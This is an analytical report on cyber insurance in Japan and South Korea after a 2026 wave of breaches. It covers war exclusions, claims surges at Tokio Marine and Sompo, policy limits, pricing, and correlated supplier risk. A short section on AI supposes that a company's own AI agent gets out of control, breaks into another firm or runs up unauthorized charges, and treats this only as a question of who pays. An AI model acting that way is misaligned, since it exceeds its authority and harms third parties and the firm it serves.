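Lost-profit cover doesn't apply when a defect in new or updated software causes an outage within 14 days of the software going into regular use. If a company rushes out a security update that crashes its online shop, the insurer could refuse to pay for the lost sales. This is still a poor reason to delay a patch, because a break-in will usually cost more than a brief outage.

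### Attacks by a state

Insurance policies, including cyber policies, usually exclude war because the losses could be enormous (黒田, 2024). But it is hard to say when a cyberattack counts as war. In 2017, malware called NotPetya, which several governments blamed on Russia, spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. Two victims, the drug maker Merck and the food company Mondelez, went to court against insurers that had invoked war exclusions. A New Jersey court ruled in Merck's favor because the old wording did not clearly cover such an attack.

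Insurers responded by rewriting the exclusion. *国家の関与するサイバー攻撃とサイバー保険の戦争免責条項について* (濵田, 2022) covers both lawsuits and the model clauses that followed at Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market.

The exclusion in Mitsui Sumitomo's brochure applies to a cyberattack that meets two conditions. A state, or someone under its direction or control, must have carried out the attack. The attack must also be part of a war or direct preparation for one, or seriously affect the victim country's essential services, security or defense. Aioi Nissay Dowa uses the same definition. Even a proven state attack on a karaoke chain would probably not meet the second condition.

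The published evidence on the autumn attacks does not meet the first condition. ARTEX's Chinese origin proves little, because anyone could download it. CrowdStrike's suspect in South Korea also used Claude Code and Grok, and nobody has treated those American products as a sign of an American operation. The suspect appeared to want money.

Tom Kellermann suggests that ransomware groups may sometimes be working with North Korean hackers, which gives an insurer slightly more basis for attributing an attack to a state. The insurer would still have to show that North Korea directed or controlled the particular attack, and that the attack seriously harmed essential services or national security. Such harm is easiest to imagine for the break-in at Arcadia, the emergency alert provider, but no one has published evidence that a state was behind it.

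From what is known so far, an insurer would have little basis for refusing claims from this wave of attacks on the grounds that a state was behind them. Further investigation could change that for an individual breach. Governments can take months to say who was behind an attack, if they ever do, and a client may need the payout long before then.

### AI used by attackers and by clients

An attacker's use of AI does not affect cover under the chamber of commerce policies, even if an AI agent carries out the attack. Both policies define a cyberattack by what the attacker does to a computer system, such as gaining unauthorized access, disrupting it, installing malware or stealing data. A client therefore doesn't have to prove whether AI was involved, which investigators have been unable to establish for most of the Japanese breaches.

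塚越 (2026), in *｢AI暴走｣で起きた損害は誰が払うのか？*, asks whether cyber insurance protects a company whose own AI agent gets out of control and attacks another firm. Neither chamber of commerce brochure has an exclusion that mentions AI, so the answer depends on terms written with people and ordinary software in mind.

If an AI agent emails customer records to the wrong address, cyber insurance policies will probably cover the leak, because they cover mistakes such as misdirected emails. A dispute is more likely if an agent breaks into another company. Policies cover some harm that a client's computer systems do to others, but they exclude cyberattacks by the client. The insurer could call the break-in the client's own attack, and the client could answer that none of its staff had ordered or expected it.

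塚越 also mentions a case in which unauthorized AI charges nearly caused a loss of about 7 million yen (roughly $42,000) in one day. The chamber of commerce policies would probably not cover such charges if the client's own AI agent incurred them, since there would be no attack, leak or outage.

Insurers could deal with these cases by excluding harm caused by a client's AI. If the exclusion applied only to AI that the client operates, the client would keep its cover against outside attackers. But an exclusion for any loss "involving AI" could also remove cover for a break-in carried out with ARTEX.

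## Claims and demand at Japanese insurers

Japan's three largest property insurance groups held earnings briefings on November 19, 2026, and two of them reported a jump in cyber claims. Tokio Marine received three times its usual number of claim notifications in October. Sompo's October claims were 2.5 times their average for the year to September 30, according to Claims Journal.

The third group, MS&AD, owns Mitsui Sumitomo and Aioi Nissay Dowa. Claims Journal quoted Yasuko Fukuda, a senior executive there, as saying the cyber market had "significant room" to expand, but reported no claims figure from the group.

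### What the October figures count

Tokio Marine and Sompo gave multiples without the underlying numbers. A threefold increase from 20 notifications a month to 60 would barely matter to an insurer of Tokio Marine's size, but one from 2,000 to 6,000 could be expensive.

The two baselines also differ. Tokio Marine compared October with a usual month, which could mean an average over one year or several. Sompo's average includes August and September, when attacks on Japanese companies were already increasing. If those two months raised the average by 20%, Sompo's October claims were three times the earlier level, the same increase as Tokio Marine's.

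Tokio Marine counted notices, and Sompo probably did too, although it called them claims. A client attacked in October would hardly have had time to pay its investigators and send the insurer the bills by the end of the month.

Notices can rise much faster than attacks because one vendor breach can lead hundreds of clients to contact their insurers. Policies that require prompt notice also encourage clients to report a suspicion before they know whether they lost anything. Some of the October notices may concern older break-ins, because IPA told companies on October 9 to search up to three months of logs. TrendAI's count of corporate incidents grew by 18% from August to September, and a tripling in October would be surprising.

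Neither insurer said how many of the claims came from AI-linked attacks. Claims Journal called the attacks "AI-fueled" in its headline, but the claim count presumably also includes ordinary ransomware and misdirected emails. Insurers may not record whether AI was involved, since the typical policy pays the same either way.

### What a busy month adds to a year

One month at three times the normal level brings in as many notifications as three normal months. The year then has the equivalent of 14 normal months instead of 12, an increase of about 17%. In general:

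increase over a normal year = months affected × (multiple − 1) / 12

Japanese insurers' fiscal year runs from April to March, so a surge that began in October could last for six months of it:

| Months affected | At 3 times normal | At 2.5 times normal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 13% |
| 3 | 50% | 38% |
| 6 | 100% | 75% |

The figures from the briefings cover only October, so they don't show whether the increase will last. Tokio Marine will receive twice as many notifications as in a normal year if the October rate continues until March, but only modestly more if October was a brief peak.

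The amount insurers pay could rise by much less than the number of notifications, or by much more. Suppose an insurer normally receives 100 notifications a month and pays half of them, at an average of 10 million yen each, for a total of 6 billion yen a year. If notifications triple for one month, it receives 200 extra. If it pays half of these too, its yearly payments rise by 17%, the same as the rise in yearly notifications. If many of the extra notifications are precautionary and it pays only a quarter of them, its payments rise by 8%.

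However, a single payment of 1 billion yen would also add 17%, with almost no change in the number of notifications. The size of the largest claims, which depends on policy limits, can therefore matter more than the number of clients who call.

### How much a typical policy can pay

Claims Journal puts typical limits at 100 million to several hundred million yen, lower than the 500 million to 1 billion yen given by IT之家, a Chinese technology site relaying a report by Japan's ITmedia. The two ranges overlap, since "several hundred million" can include 500 million and more. The rest of the difference may come from client size. IT之家's range matches the highest limits for response costs and damages in the chamber of commerce policies for smaller firms, amounts that might be ordinary for a large company. Neither source gives an average or the number of policies at each limit, so it is impossible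 to tell which range is more typical.

For a small firm, 100 million yen is enough for many incidents. Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance (2026) gave a seminar audience these rough costs for small and medium-sized companies:

| Cost | Typical amount |
|---|---|
| Investigation | 3–4 million yen; sometimes tens of millions if several machines need checking |
| Call center for three months | 7–10 million yen |
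| Prepaid cards for 10,000 people | 6.5 million yen |
| Restoring systems | Sometimes several million to tens of millions of yen |
| Lost profit if the business stops completely | Tens to hundreds of millions of yen |

A simple investigation, the call center and the cards together cost about 17 to 21 million yen. A long stoppage alone could use up a limit of 100 million yen, but only if the firm had bought cover for lost profit.

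The largest breaches cost far more than any of these limits. Park24 expects to lose 5.5 billion yen. If it had a policy with a 1 billion yen limit, its insurer would pay at most 18% of the loss and Park24 would bear the rest. Limits like these help explain how an insurer could avoid a very bad year even though its clients suffered severe losses in the autumn.

### Tokio Marine's forecast

Yoshinari Endo, a managing executive officer at Tokio Marine, expected the attacks to have some effect on full-year results, Claims Journal reported. But he said losses should stay within the assumptions in the company's plan from the start of the year. Tokio Marine expects its cyber business to remain profitable in the fiscal year to March 2027.

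That is compatible with a tripling in October, because an insurer's plan normally leaves some room for a bad month and many notifications will end in small payments or none. Tokio Marine may also recover part of its larger losses from reinsurers.

It is less clear that the forecast would survive a long surge. Take an invented insurer that normally spends 40 yen of every 100 yen in premiums on claims and 35 yen on staff, commissions and other expenses, which leaves a profit of 25 yen. If payments rise in line with notifications, the results are:

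| Yen per 100 yen of premiums | Normal year | One month at 3 times normal | Six months at 3 times normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 40 | 47 | 80 |
| Expenses | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Profit or loss | 25 | 18 | −15 |

This insurer would start to lose money if the surge lasted nearly four months. Claims Journal did not report the losses Tokio Marine assumed in its plan, so nobody outside the company can do the same calculation with real figures. Endo presumably expected either a short surge or fairly small payments.

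Claims will affect this year's results even if the bills arrive later, because an insurer sets money aside when it learns of a claim, based on what it expects to pay, and adjusts the amount later. Early estimates for a data leak are uncertain because the insured company may not yet know how many customers were affected or whether they will sue. Tokio Marine's results for the year could therefore look fine in March and later prove too optimistic.

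Tokio Marine can tighten its terms for riskier clients, as Endo said it might, but this will do little about attacks on clients whose policies are already in force.

The briefing took place less than three weeks after the end of October. Endo could see the claims, so his forecast was reasonable at that point, though he also had good reason to reassure shareholders. Claims Journal agreed that the surge had not yet significantly reduced earnings.

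### Inquiries and purchases

Junsuke Koike, an executive vice president of the Sompo group, told investors that inquiries about raising coverage amounts or adding types of cover had reached three times their normal level. Most of these presumably came from companies that already had a policy.

Sompo Japan has received three times as many inquiries since October as in the month before, IT之家 reported. Callers asked how soon they could be covered and what help they would get after an incident. The question about timing suggests many had no policy.

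If an existing client raises its limit, Sompo collects a larger premium and takes on more risk from that client, but it gains no new contract. A first-time buyer adds a contract and slightly increases the number of insured companies.

Ziegler (2026), in *Nach schweren Hackerangriffen steigt bei Unternehmen in Japan die Nachfrage nach speziellen Versicherungen*, reported on November 4 that more and more Japanese companies were taking out policies against hacking and data leaks. This is plausible, but no insurer appears to have published how many policies it has sold since October.

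Even businesses that want cover immediately can take time to appear in such figures. Sompo Japan sells a group policy to small businesses that belong to local societies of commerce and industry. According to the brochure, *商工会の情報セキュリティサポート保険* (2026), cover starts on the first of each month and lasts a year. A shop owner who called in mid-October could not have been covered before November 1. A company that wants a higher limit may also wait until its next renewal.

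South Korea's experience gives reason to doubt that most inquiries will become purchases. An insurance industry official there told 홍 that inquiries rise briefly after a major hack and then fall, partly because of the cost. Small firms inquired often after the 2025 attack on SK Telecom but were less likely than large ones to buy.

Sompo's scanning service, which began on December 1, lets a company without a policy have one basic check of its internet-facing systems before deciding whether to buy one, according to FinWave Japan's *損保ジャパンなど3社、サイバー保険契約者へASM提供を12月1日から開始* (2026). A bad result might persuade the company that it needs insurance, but it might also make Sompo less willing to insure it.

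### Contracts and small firms

Japanese companies were buying more cyber insurance long before the autumn. IT之家, citing the General Insurance Association of Japan, reports that the number of contracts rose from about 26,000 in fiscal 2016 to about 345,000 in fiscal 2025. That is a 13-fold increase, or about 33% a year on average.

Fiscal 2025 ended in March 2026, before the attacks, so none of this growth was a response to them. At the average growth rate, the number of contracts would reach about 460,000 in fiscal 2026 even without the attacks. Only a count well above that would be good evidence that October's inquiries led to an unusual number of purchases.

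In the association's 2025 survey, 8.8% of respondents from small and medium-sized businesses said they had cyber insurance, up from 4.1% in fiscal 2021. About half did not know it existed.

The association's online survey, described in its release *中小企業の半数以上がリスク対策として「損害保険への加入」と回答* (2025), ran from August 29 to September 1, 2025, and covered 1,050 owners and employees who were involved with insurance contracts. If everyone answered the question about cyber insurance, 8.8% is about 92 people, and the margin of error is a little under two percentage points either way.

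The result may also be too high because the survey covered only businesses where someone deals with insurance, and other businesses are unlikely to have a cyber policy. Even among respondents who handle insurance, about half had never heard of the product.

The survey result fits the count of 345,000 contracts reasonably well, since 8.8% of Japan's roughly 3.4 million small and medium-sized businesses would be about 300,000. The comparison is approximate because the count also includes large companies' contracts, and one group contract can cover many small businesses.

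Price may be less of a barrier for small firms than not knowing that cyber insurance exists. The food manufacturer in Mitsui Sumitomo's example would pay less than 0.01% of its sales for a policy without lost-profit cover, and Sompo Japan's group policy offers discounts that can reach 60% or more to firms that submit a security checklist. These prices don't seem prohibitive, at least for basic cover.

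In 2025, more businesses were already interested in cyber insurance than had bought it. Of the association's respondents, 25.5% wanted to insure against cyber risk, second only to natural disasters at 39.5%. The share who saw cyber risk as a threat to their business had slipped from the year before to 32.7%, though it was still about ten points higher than when the surveys began. The autumn leaks have probably raised that share again. More than a third of the businesses had not reviewed their insurance for at least five years, or had never done so, and news alone may not persuade them to buy.

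Going without insurance may be reasonable for a small firm. Small and medium-sized businesses made up about 60% of the 123 ransomware cases that police recorded in the first half of 2026, but they are more than 99% of all Japanese companies, so each one is much less likely than a large company to have a reported attack. However, a small firm is also less able to pay 10 million yen for recovery from its own funds, which is the kind of loss insurance is meant to cover.

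The choice also matters to other companies. Sompo Japan's brochure cites an IPA survey in which about 70% of the businesses that suffered a cyber incident said it had affected their business partners. An insured supplier can hire help sooner and is more likely to be able to compensate its clients.

### Break-ins at the insurers themselves

Tokio Marine Direct, a group company that sells car insurance online, detected suspicious access to its customer pages on November 4 and blocked the address it came from. The next day it announced that customer data had leaked. It had so far identified 74 affected contracts, according to すまほん!!'s *「ドコモの自動車保険」の引受会社にも不正アクセス、契約者情報が漏えい。Web手続きを全面停止* (2026).

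The number is far smaller than in the leaks at SOURCENEXT or Burger King, but car insurers know a lot about their customers. The pages held names, addresses, dates of birth, policy details and claims history. For some customers, the pages may also have contained bank details, information about injuries and illnesses, and data on the other person in an accident, who might not be a Tokio Marine Direct customer.

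The company cut its connection to the service the intruder had used to get in. It also stopped all online procedures for two car insurance products, including new quotes and applications, and asked existing customers to telephone instead. Accident reports and roadside assistance continued around the clock. Because the company sells online, the lost sales could easily cost it more than compensating the holders of 74 contracts.

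By November 5 the company had found no misuse of the data and no malware. It was still investigating the cause, so it is unknown whether the attacker used AI. NTT Docomo, the mobile operator whose brand is on one of the two products, detected a break-in on the same day and said data on up to about 300,000 customers might have leaked. Neither company has said whether the two incidents are connected.

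The attack on Scala Communications, a supplier to Sompo Japan, may have exposed about 60,000 of the insurer's customer records (三村, 2026, *損保ジャパン、約6万件の顧客情報漏えいの可能性 大和証券・シチズン時計と同じ委託先に不正アクセス*). The Financial Services Agency had already told insurers in December 2025 to supervise their contractors thoroughly, after cyberattacks on contractors had repeatedly exposed insurers' customer data (*業界団体との意見交換会において金融庁が提起した主な論点*, 2025).

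Neither leak is known to have included the files of cyber insurance clients. Such files would be especially useful to a criminal because they can include the detailed security information a company gave its insurer and the amount the insurer would pay after an attack.

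## Premiums, limits and payouts in South Korea

South Korean law requires some companies to insure against data leaks, and most of them buy only the required minimum. Large companies, however, are spending much more on voluntary policies that cover more kinds of loss. As a result, the five main insurers' cyber premiums rose 40% in the first nine months of 2026, while the number of policies in force rose only about 4%.

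### Two compulsory policies and a voluntary package

*외형 커진 사이버 보험 '착시효과'⋯보험사·기업, 보장 수요 '엇박자'* (홍, 2026) lists the four types of policy on the market. *해킹 공포에 손보사 '사이버패키지' 보험료 43% 급증* (정, 2026) gives the rules on who must buy insurance.

| Policy | Who buys it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transaction liability | Compulsory for financial firms and electronic finance companies | What the firm owes customers when an electronic transaction goes wrong |
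| Personal data liability | Compulsory for companies with revenue of at least 1 billion won and data on a daily average of at least 10,000 people | What the company owes people whose data leaks |
| Internet liability | Voluntary | What the company owes others for system failures, blocked websites, copyright infringement or leaked trade secrets |
| Cyber package | Voluntary | Liability to others, plus the client's own costs |

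The first policy matters if an intruder moves money out of a customer's account. The second is more relevant to the autumn leaks at the large banks, which exposed data but involved no known theft from accounts.

김 and 홍 (2026) explained in *사이버보험 26% 늘 때… 배상 보험료는 감소* that a company can set aside its own reserve instead of buying the data policy. In a companion article, *사이버보험 법정기준 10억… 그 이상 가입하는 기업 20%뿐*, they put the legal standard for this cover at 1 billion won (about $740,000) and reported that only about 20% of companies buy more.

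One billion won compensates 10,000 people at the usual court award of 100,000 won per victim. Insurance also becomes compulsory at 10,000 people. For a company with a million customers, that amount would compensate 1% of them. If a court awarded the statutory maximum of 3 million won each, it would cover 333 people.

The data policy is also narrow. A factsheet from the insurer Chubb (2024) lists damages and legal defense costs as the basic cover. Clients have to add cover for crisis management costs as an extra. Chubb does not sell the policy to web portals, social networks or exchanges, including cryptocurrency exchanges. If the law requires such a company to have cover, it would have to find another insurer or build up a reserve.

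Neither compulsory policy covers a stoppage in the policyholder's own business. In 2024 a computer virus stopped the production management system at two Kumho Tire plants (홍, *일상화된 AI 해킹⋯"기업 보안 역량 따라 보험료 차등화해야"*, 2026). To insure against that stoppage, Kumho Tire would have needed a package that covers lost business.

Packages can pay for data recovery, lost business, reputation management and extortion payments. Chubb's *사이버위험관리보험 (II)* (2026) covers recovery of data lost through programming mistakes and human error as well as hacking. According to 홍, packages also cover regulatory penalties. The Japanese policies for smaller firms exclude ransoms and fines.

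Cover for penalties has become more attractive since September, when South Korea raised the maximum fine for the most serious data leaks to 10% of a company's revenue. But contracts differ in what they cover and how much they pay, and a fine near that maximum would exceed almost any policy's limit.

### The five largest banks and their unused cover

South Korea's five largest banks had 70 billion won (about $52 million) of basic cover for data-leak liability but received no payouts between 2022 and July 2026, according to 서울신문's *700억 보장에도 지급 '0원'… 5대 은행 개인정보 배상보험 '빈틈'* (2026). Companies across all industries received 25 payments totaling 1.298 billion won (about $960,000).

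The 70 billion won is probably the five banks' combined limit, an average of 14 billion won each, but this is unconfirmed. In a leak like Shinhan's, awards of 100,000 won to all 25,000 customers would cost 2.5 billion won, well within a limit of either 14 billion or 70 billion won. At the same rate, a leak affecting a million customers would cost 100 billion won, more than either limit.

A bank may receive nothing from its insurer because no customer sues, the bank wins in court or the damages stay below its deductible. The record therefore doesn't mean that insurers refused to pay. 서울신문 attributes it to the difficulty of proving that a bank is liable and how much the customer lost. This is plausible, but the number of claims the banks made would better show whether the insurance had failed.

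The period also ended two months before attackers first reached KB Kookmin, so the record can't show how insurers will treat the autumn leaks.

The 25 payments averaged about 52 million won, or 5% of the legal standard. At most one can have reached 1 billion won, since two would have exceeded the total paid. Low limits therefore cannot explain why companies received so little in these years, though they would matter much more after a very large leak.

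The data policy appears to cost insurers little. Payouts averaged about 142 million won per half-year, while five insurers collected 4.5 billion won in premiums for it in the first half of 2026. Payouts were therefore roughly 3% of premiums, assuming premiums were similar in earlier years. Lawsuits over the large leaks of 2025 could still raise that share considerably.

### What a bank must owe before its insurer pays

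A liability policy pays what the client legally owes someone else. If a Shinhan customer demands compensation because her income and loan limit leaked, the insurer pays only once the bank's liability and the amount are settled. A court can decide both, or the bank can agree on an amount with her, normally with the insurer's consent.

South Korea's privacy law eases both steps for customers, though a court can still reject a claim if they clearly suffered no harm.

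A customer who wants to recover money lost to a phone scammer has the harder task of showing that this leak led to the scam. If she can't, the bank may owe her nothing for the scam, in which case its insurer will have nothing to reimburse.

The bank's own interests make a payout less likely. It can claim on its policy for damages only once its debt to the customer is established, but in court it will usually argue that it owes nothing. If the bank wins, the insurer may pay its legal fees, but the customer gets nothing. Liability insurance is meant to protect the bank's finances, so the size of the banks' cover is a poor measure of how well customers are protected.

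The heads of KB Kookmin, Shinhan and Hana have promised to compensate customers in full for secondary harm. If a bank pays people to whom it is not legally liable, a policy that covers only legal damages will probably not reimburse it. A bank that requires little proof from claimants will therefore probably bear part of the cost itself, unless its insurer agrees to that standard of proof first.

Thieves also took money from pooled customer accounts at smaller financial companies. If a company replaces the money before a customer misses it, the company has a loss of its own and may not be liable to anyone. It might then need theft cover rather than liability cover, depending on how the policy treats pooled money.

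### Higher premiums from almost the same number of contracts

홍's figures cover the five main non-life insurers: Samsung Fire, Hyundai Marine, DB, Meritz and KB.

| | January–September 2025 | January–September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct premiums | 37.3 billion won | 52.2 billion won | +40% |
| New contracts | 3,527 | 3,642 | +3.3% |
| Contracts in force | 6,302 | 6,546 | +3.9% |
| Premiums per contract in force | 5.9 million won | 8.0 million won | +35% |

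Only 255 of the new contracts, or 7%, were packages, but they brought in about 38.3 billion won, or 73% of premiums. If all of that came from those 255 contracts, they cost an average of 150 million won (about $111,000) each. The other new contracts would have cost an average of about 4 million won each.

About 100 extra packages at 150 million won each would account for the entire rise in premiums. The five insurers' 40% growth could therefore have come from sales to a hundred more large companies, with no change among small firms. An industry official quoted by 홍 attributed the growth to large companies buying cover after hacks at other major companies, and thought rising claims had probably pushed up prices too. The number of packages sold in 2025 would help show how much each cause contributed.

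The same shift continued in the first half of the year. Package premiums rose by 7 billion won, or 43.5%, while total premiums rose by 6.6 billion won because premiums for the other policies fell slightly.

Premiums for the data policy also fell, by 2.7%, even though new contracts rose 7.1%, according to 김 and 홍. Premiums per new contract therefore fell by about 9%, to roughly 2.1 million won (about $1,500). The new buyers may have been smaller, or insurers may have cut prices. Some large companies may also have moved their cover into packages, in which case the fall would not mean less money for victims.

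From July to September 2026, premiums were about 67% higher than a year earlier, but the insurers signed 5% fewer new contracts (1,156). The gap between growth in premiums and growth in new contracts was widening just before the autumn attacks. The July to September figures are the nine-month totals minus the first-half totals.

Almost none of this growth can be a response to those attacks. Attackers first reached KB Kookmin only three days before the period ended, and the five insurers' premiums had already risen 23.8% in 2025, to 52.5 billion won, according to 정. The figures for October to December will be the first useful evidence about the autumn, but they won't reflect companies that are waiting for their next renewal.

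Experts estimate the whole market at 60 to 65 billion won a year, according to 박's *공공재 전락한 '개인정보'…걸음마도 못 뗀 한국 '사이버보험'* (2026). The five insurers alone will exceed that range in 2026 if they collect as much in the last three months as they did a year earlier.

The market is still small for a country with so many large companies. 홍 noted that in a 2025 survey of 300 information security staff by the Korean Fire Protection Association, an insurance industry body, 67.7% knew of cyber insurance but only 6.9% reported having it. That is about 21 people, so the exact percentage is not very reliable. Lack of awareness seems to be a smaller obstacle than in Japan, although security staff are more likely than other employees to have heard of the product.

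### The dispute over limits and price

Companies complain that they would pay a high premium for a limit that covers only a fraction of a serious loss. 홍 reported that a hack at a large company can cost several hundred billion won. Some companies also want cover for harm that is hard to measure, such as reputational damage beyond the cost of a public relations firm.

Insurers reply that they can't price the risk fairly because they can't measure it. Kim Su-bin, a researcher at the Korea Insurance Research Institute, told 정 that hackers' methods all differ and that insurers have fewer past cases to learn from than for other risks. The data policy's record supports her, because twenty-five payments in more than four and a half years are too few to estimate how often a large leak happens, let alone how much it costs.

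The cases insurers do have may also be out of date. An industry official told 홍 that attacks change too quickly for past incidents to predict the number or size of future losses. AI could make this worse if it lets people with modest skills carry out attacks that once required a specialist. However, many of the breached firms had not taken ordinary precautions, and an insurer can check for a missing patch without a long history of claims.

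Even an insurer with excellent data would be wary of a single huge claim. At the rate of the first nine months of 2026, the five insurers together collect about 70 billion won a year in cyber premiums. A fully insured loss of 200 billion won at one client would use up nearly three years of those premiums. Insurers therefore keep limits low and rely heavily on foreign reinsurers to share the risk. If a reinsurer raises its price or narrows its terms, a South Korean insurer may be unable to offer a higher limit, even to a client willing to pay for it. A loss that hits many clients at once would strain insurers further.

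I think the companies have the better argument about the compulsory data policy. Past payouts under it have been tiny compared with premiums, and Kim also considers its limits too small. There seems to be room for more cover at the same price, at least for companies that hold modest amounts of data. I think the insurers have the better argument about the packages for large companies. One bad claim could wipe out years of profit, so a low limit is a reasonable precaution.

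Caution on both sides does harm in the long run. When companies decline to buy, insurers collect fewer premiums and see fewer claims, so they have little money or information to support higher limits. In another survey by the Fire Protection Association, 83.6% of 110 specialists said companies had too little insurance for the risks they face. Some of these specialists work in insurance and would benefit from higher sales, but the low limits on the data policy also suggest that companies are underinsured.

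### Standard terms

A cyber insurance expert quoted by 홍 called for standard policy terms and types of cover, and thought no single insurer or company could set these standards.

Standard terms would let buyers compare quotes properly. At present, a cheaper package may leave out lost business or put a low limit on data recovery. Standard terms would also help insurers pool their claims data, because "data recovery cost" would mean the same thing at every company. Few other proposals deal directly with the lack of data, though collecting enough claims would take years.

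Standard terms would not by themselves raise limits. The data policy already has a common legal standard, and about 80% of companies buy only that. A standard package with a low suggested limit could have the same result. Large companies also have unusual risks, so they would still need to negotiate additions. A basic package with a short list of optional extras would probably work better than one set of terms for everyone.

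### Looser capital rules

Regulators require insurers to hold capital so that they can still pay clients if claims are much higher than expected. Chung Kwang-min, the POSTECH professor who doubts that companies can block every automated attack, told Hong that the government should loosen these rules. He wants insurers to build the capacity to sell cyber cover and manage their clients' risks and security.

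If each policy tied up less capital, insurers could sell more cover or keep more of the risk instead of passing it to foreign reinsurers. That might lower prices. But capital is most useful when losses are hard to predict, and insurers say cyber losses are. A regulator that accepts their complaint about missing data has a good reason to keep the capital requirement high.

A general reduction in requirements therefore looks premature to me. The case is stronger for lowering them on small policies with firm limits, where the insurer knows the most it can lose on each client. The government could also loosen the rules that make it hard for insurers to offer security services without reducing the money available for claims. Chung added that insurers need to review their own internal controls, which seems wise because they hold detailed information about their clients' weaknesses.

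### Insurance with security services

The expert who wanted standard terms also wanted insurers to provide security management, advice on prevention and help dealing with the public, both before and after an attack. This help has a clear advantage over a higher coverage limit because, if it prevents a leak, customers don't have to prove anything in court.

It could also give insurers some of the information they lack. An insurer that monitors a client's systems learns which flaws remain and can charge more until the client fixes them. Kwak Hoon of the Korean Fire Protection Association told a seminar on November 17 that nothing connects a company's security to its premium, as 홍 reported. He proposed adapting ISMS-P, a state-recognized certificate for security and privacy management, for insurers.

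Only about 1,500 companies hold the ISMS-P certificate, so Kwak's proposal would initially leave out most small firms. According to Hong, the certificate has also proved limited as attacks become automated. An insurer that gave a large discount for the certificate alone might reward good paperwork. Recent test results and proof that the company has fixed any flaws found would be better grounds for a discount.

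Most South Korean insurers would need outside help to run such services. Insurers abroad are already making deals with specialists. Munich Re agreed in August to buy the cyber insurer At-Bay at a valuation of $575 million, and Allianz Commercial agreed in May to transfer its standalone cyber business to Coalition, another specialist. Kim told 정 that South Korean security companies could provide the technology while insurers provide the capital. Hanwha General Insurance already has a cyber insurance department.

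Money is a serious obstacle for small clients. The premium on a 150 million won package can fund regular testing, but the premium on a data policy, about 2 million won, can fund little more than an automated scan. Such a scan might find an unpatched server but miss a flaw like the one at Shinhan, where attackers bypassed the login check on a service for loan agents.

Group policies could spread some of the cost. Kwak said his association was discussing them with major insurers and small businesses, and he wants government support to include more firms. He also proposed that the state share the risk. Public money would make cover cheaper, but insured firms should have to meet a minimum level of security, or taxpayers could pay for losses that a free software update would have prevented.

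The government could also raise the legal minimum for the data policy, which would make more money available for customers' claims after a very large leak. A higher minimum would have made little difference to the 25 payments since 2022, because almost all were far below 1 billion won. A clear rule on how to link a scam to a leak would probably help most customers more than a higher limit.

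## How insurers price and limit losses that strike many clients at once

An insurer's premiums have to cover its payouts over many years, and it also needs enough money to survive the worst year. A break-in at a supplier like IDC Frontier can make one year far worse than the others, even if the insurer has priced every policy correctly on average.

### Why past claims can mislead

A premium starts from the client's expected loss:

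expected loss = frequency × average cost

A client with a 2% chance each year of losing 100 million yen has an expected loss of 2 million yen a year (about $12,000). The insurer adds amounts for its expenses, its profit and the risk of a bad year. If it expects to pay out 40 yen in claims for every 100 yen in premiums, it charges the client 5 million yen a year.

Small firms in Japan pay far less than that. In March, Mitsui Sumitomo Insurance gave sample premiums for a haulier, a food manufacturer and a supermarket, each with sales of 1 billion yen. The premiums ranged from about 100,000 to 310,000 yen a year for 100 million yen of third-party cover and another 100 million yen for response costs. If 40% of the premium goes on claims, the insurer expects each client to have a 20-million-yen breach once every 160 to 500 years.

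These prices include a 60% discount for filling in a security checklist. Without the discount, they would be two and a half times as high, so they depend heavily on what clients report about themselves.

Insurers estimate the frequency and cost of future claims from past ones, which works well only if next year resembles the last few. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) notes that insurers' prices lag the actual cost of claims. An insurer might use claims up to December 2025 to price a policy that runs from April 2026 to March 2027. The autumn attacks came halfway through such a policy, and the insurer normally can't raise the price before renewal.

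Costs were already rising quickly. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *保険を利用してサイバーレジリエンスの強化を図る*, put the median loss per incident at nearly $3 million, up from $190,000 fifteen years earlier, or about 20% growth a year. The average loss in the most expensive tenth of incidents grew by about 10% a year, to more than $28 million in 2024. At those rates, an insurer relying on three-year-old costs would underestimate current losses by 25% to 40%.

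AI is more likely to affect the frequency of claims, because it lowers attackers' costs. Suppose that breaking into a small firm takes 500,000 yen of skilled labor and brings the criminal 300,000 yen on average. Nobody attempts it, and the firm goes ten years without a claim. If an AI agent cuts the cost to 50,000 yen, the attack becomes profitable even though the firm's security has not changed. The insurer had charged the firm a low premium because of its clean record, which was the result of attackers' high costs.

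The figures are invented, but the mechanism fits what security experts told Reuters about AI making attacks easier for criminals in Japan and South Korea. Nobody has published measurements of how far attackers' costs have fallen.

Claims data won't directly show AI's role in losses. *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that businesses rank AI as their second-biggest risk in a survey by the insurer Allianz, yet AI is not among the top 20 categories in insurance claims. Allianz says most insurers aren't yet set up to track AI-driven claims, and many losses end up under other labels. Insurers could record a break-in with ARTEX as an ordinary intrusion.

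An insurer could give more weight to recent claims. But if it treats October 2026 as normal and the surge fades, it will overcharge its clients and may lose them to competitors.

### How one shared supplier changes the risk

Take an invented insurer with 1,000 clients, each with a 2% chance a year of a 100-million-yen loss. It expects 20 claims a year, costing 2 billion yen. If the losses are independent, so that one client's loss makes another's no more likely, the number of claims stays fairly steady. Its standard deviation, which measures how far a typical year falls from the average, is:

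√(1,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 4.4 claims

The insurer would get more than 35 claims less than once in a thousand years.

Now suppose that 200 of the clients use the same cloud company. The cloud company has a 2% chance of failing each year, and if it does, all 200 lose 100 million yen. They face no other risk. The insurer still expects 20 claims: 16 from the 800 independent clients and an average of 4 from the 200 cloud users. But those 200 claims arrive together or not at all, so the standard deviation is now:

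√(800 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 200² × 0.02 × 0.98) ≈ 28 claims

| | Chance in a year | Average claims | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cloud company keeps running | 98% | 16 | 1.6 billion yen |
| The cloud company fails | 2% | 216 | 21.6 billion yen |

If the insurer collects 5 billion yen in premiums and spends 1.75 billion on expenses, it earns 1.65 billion in an ordinary year. If the cloud company fails, the insurer loses more than 18 billion yen (about $110 million), or eleven ordinary years' profit. The business makes money on average, but it could still bankrupt the insurer if the failure comes early.

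The insurer's own records may not show this risk, because the cloud company has an 82% chance of going ten years without failing. The insurer would then have seen about 16 claims a year and might cut its premiums by a fifth, only because the failure had not happened yet.

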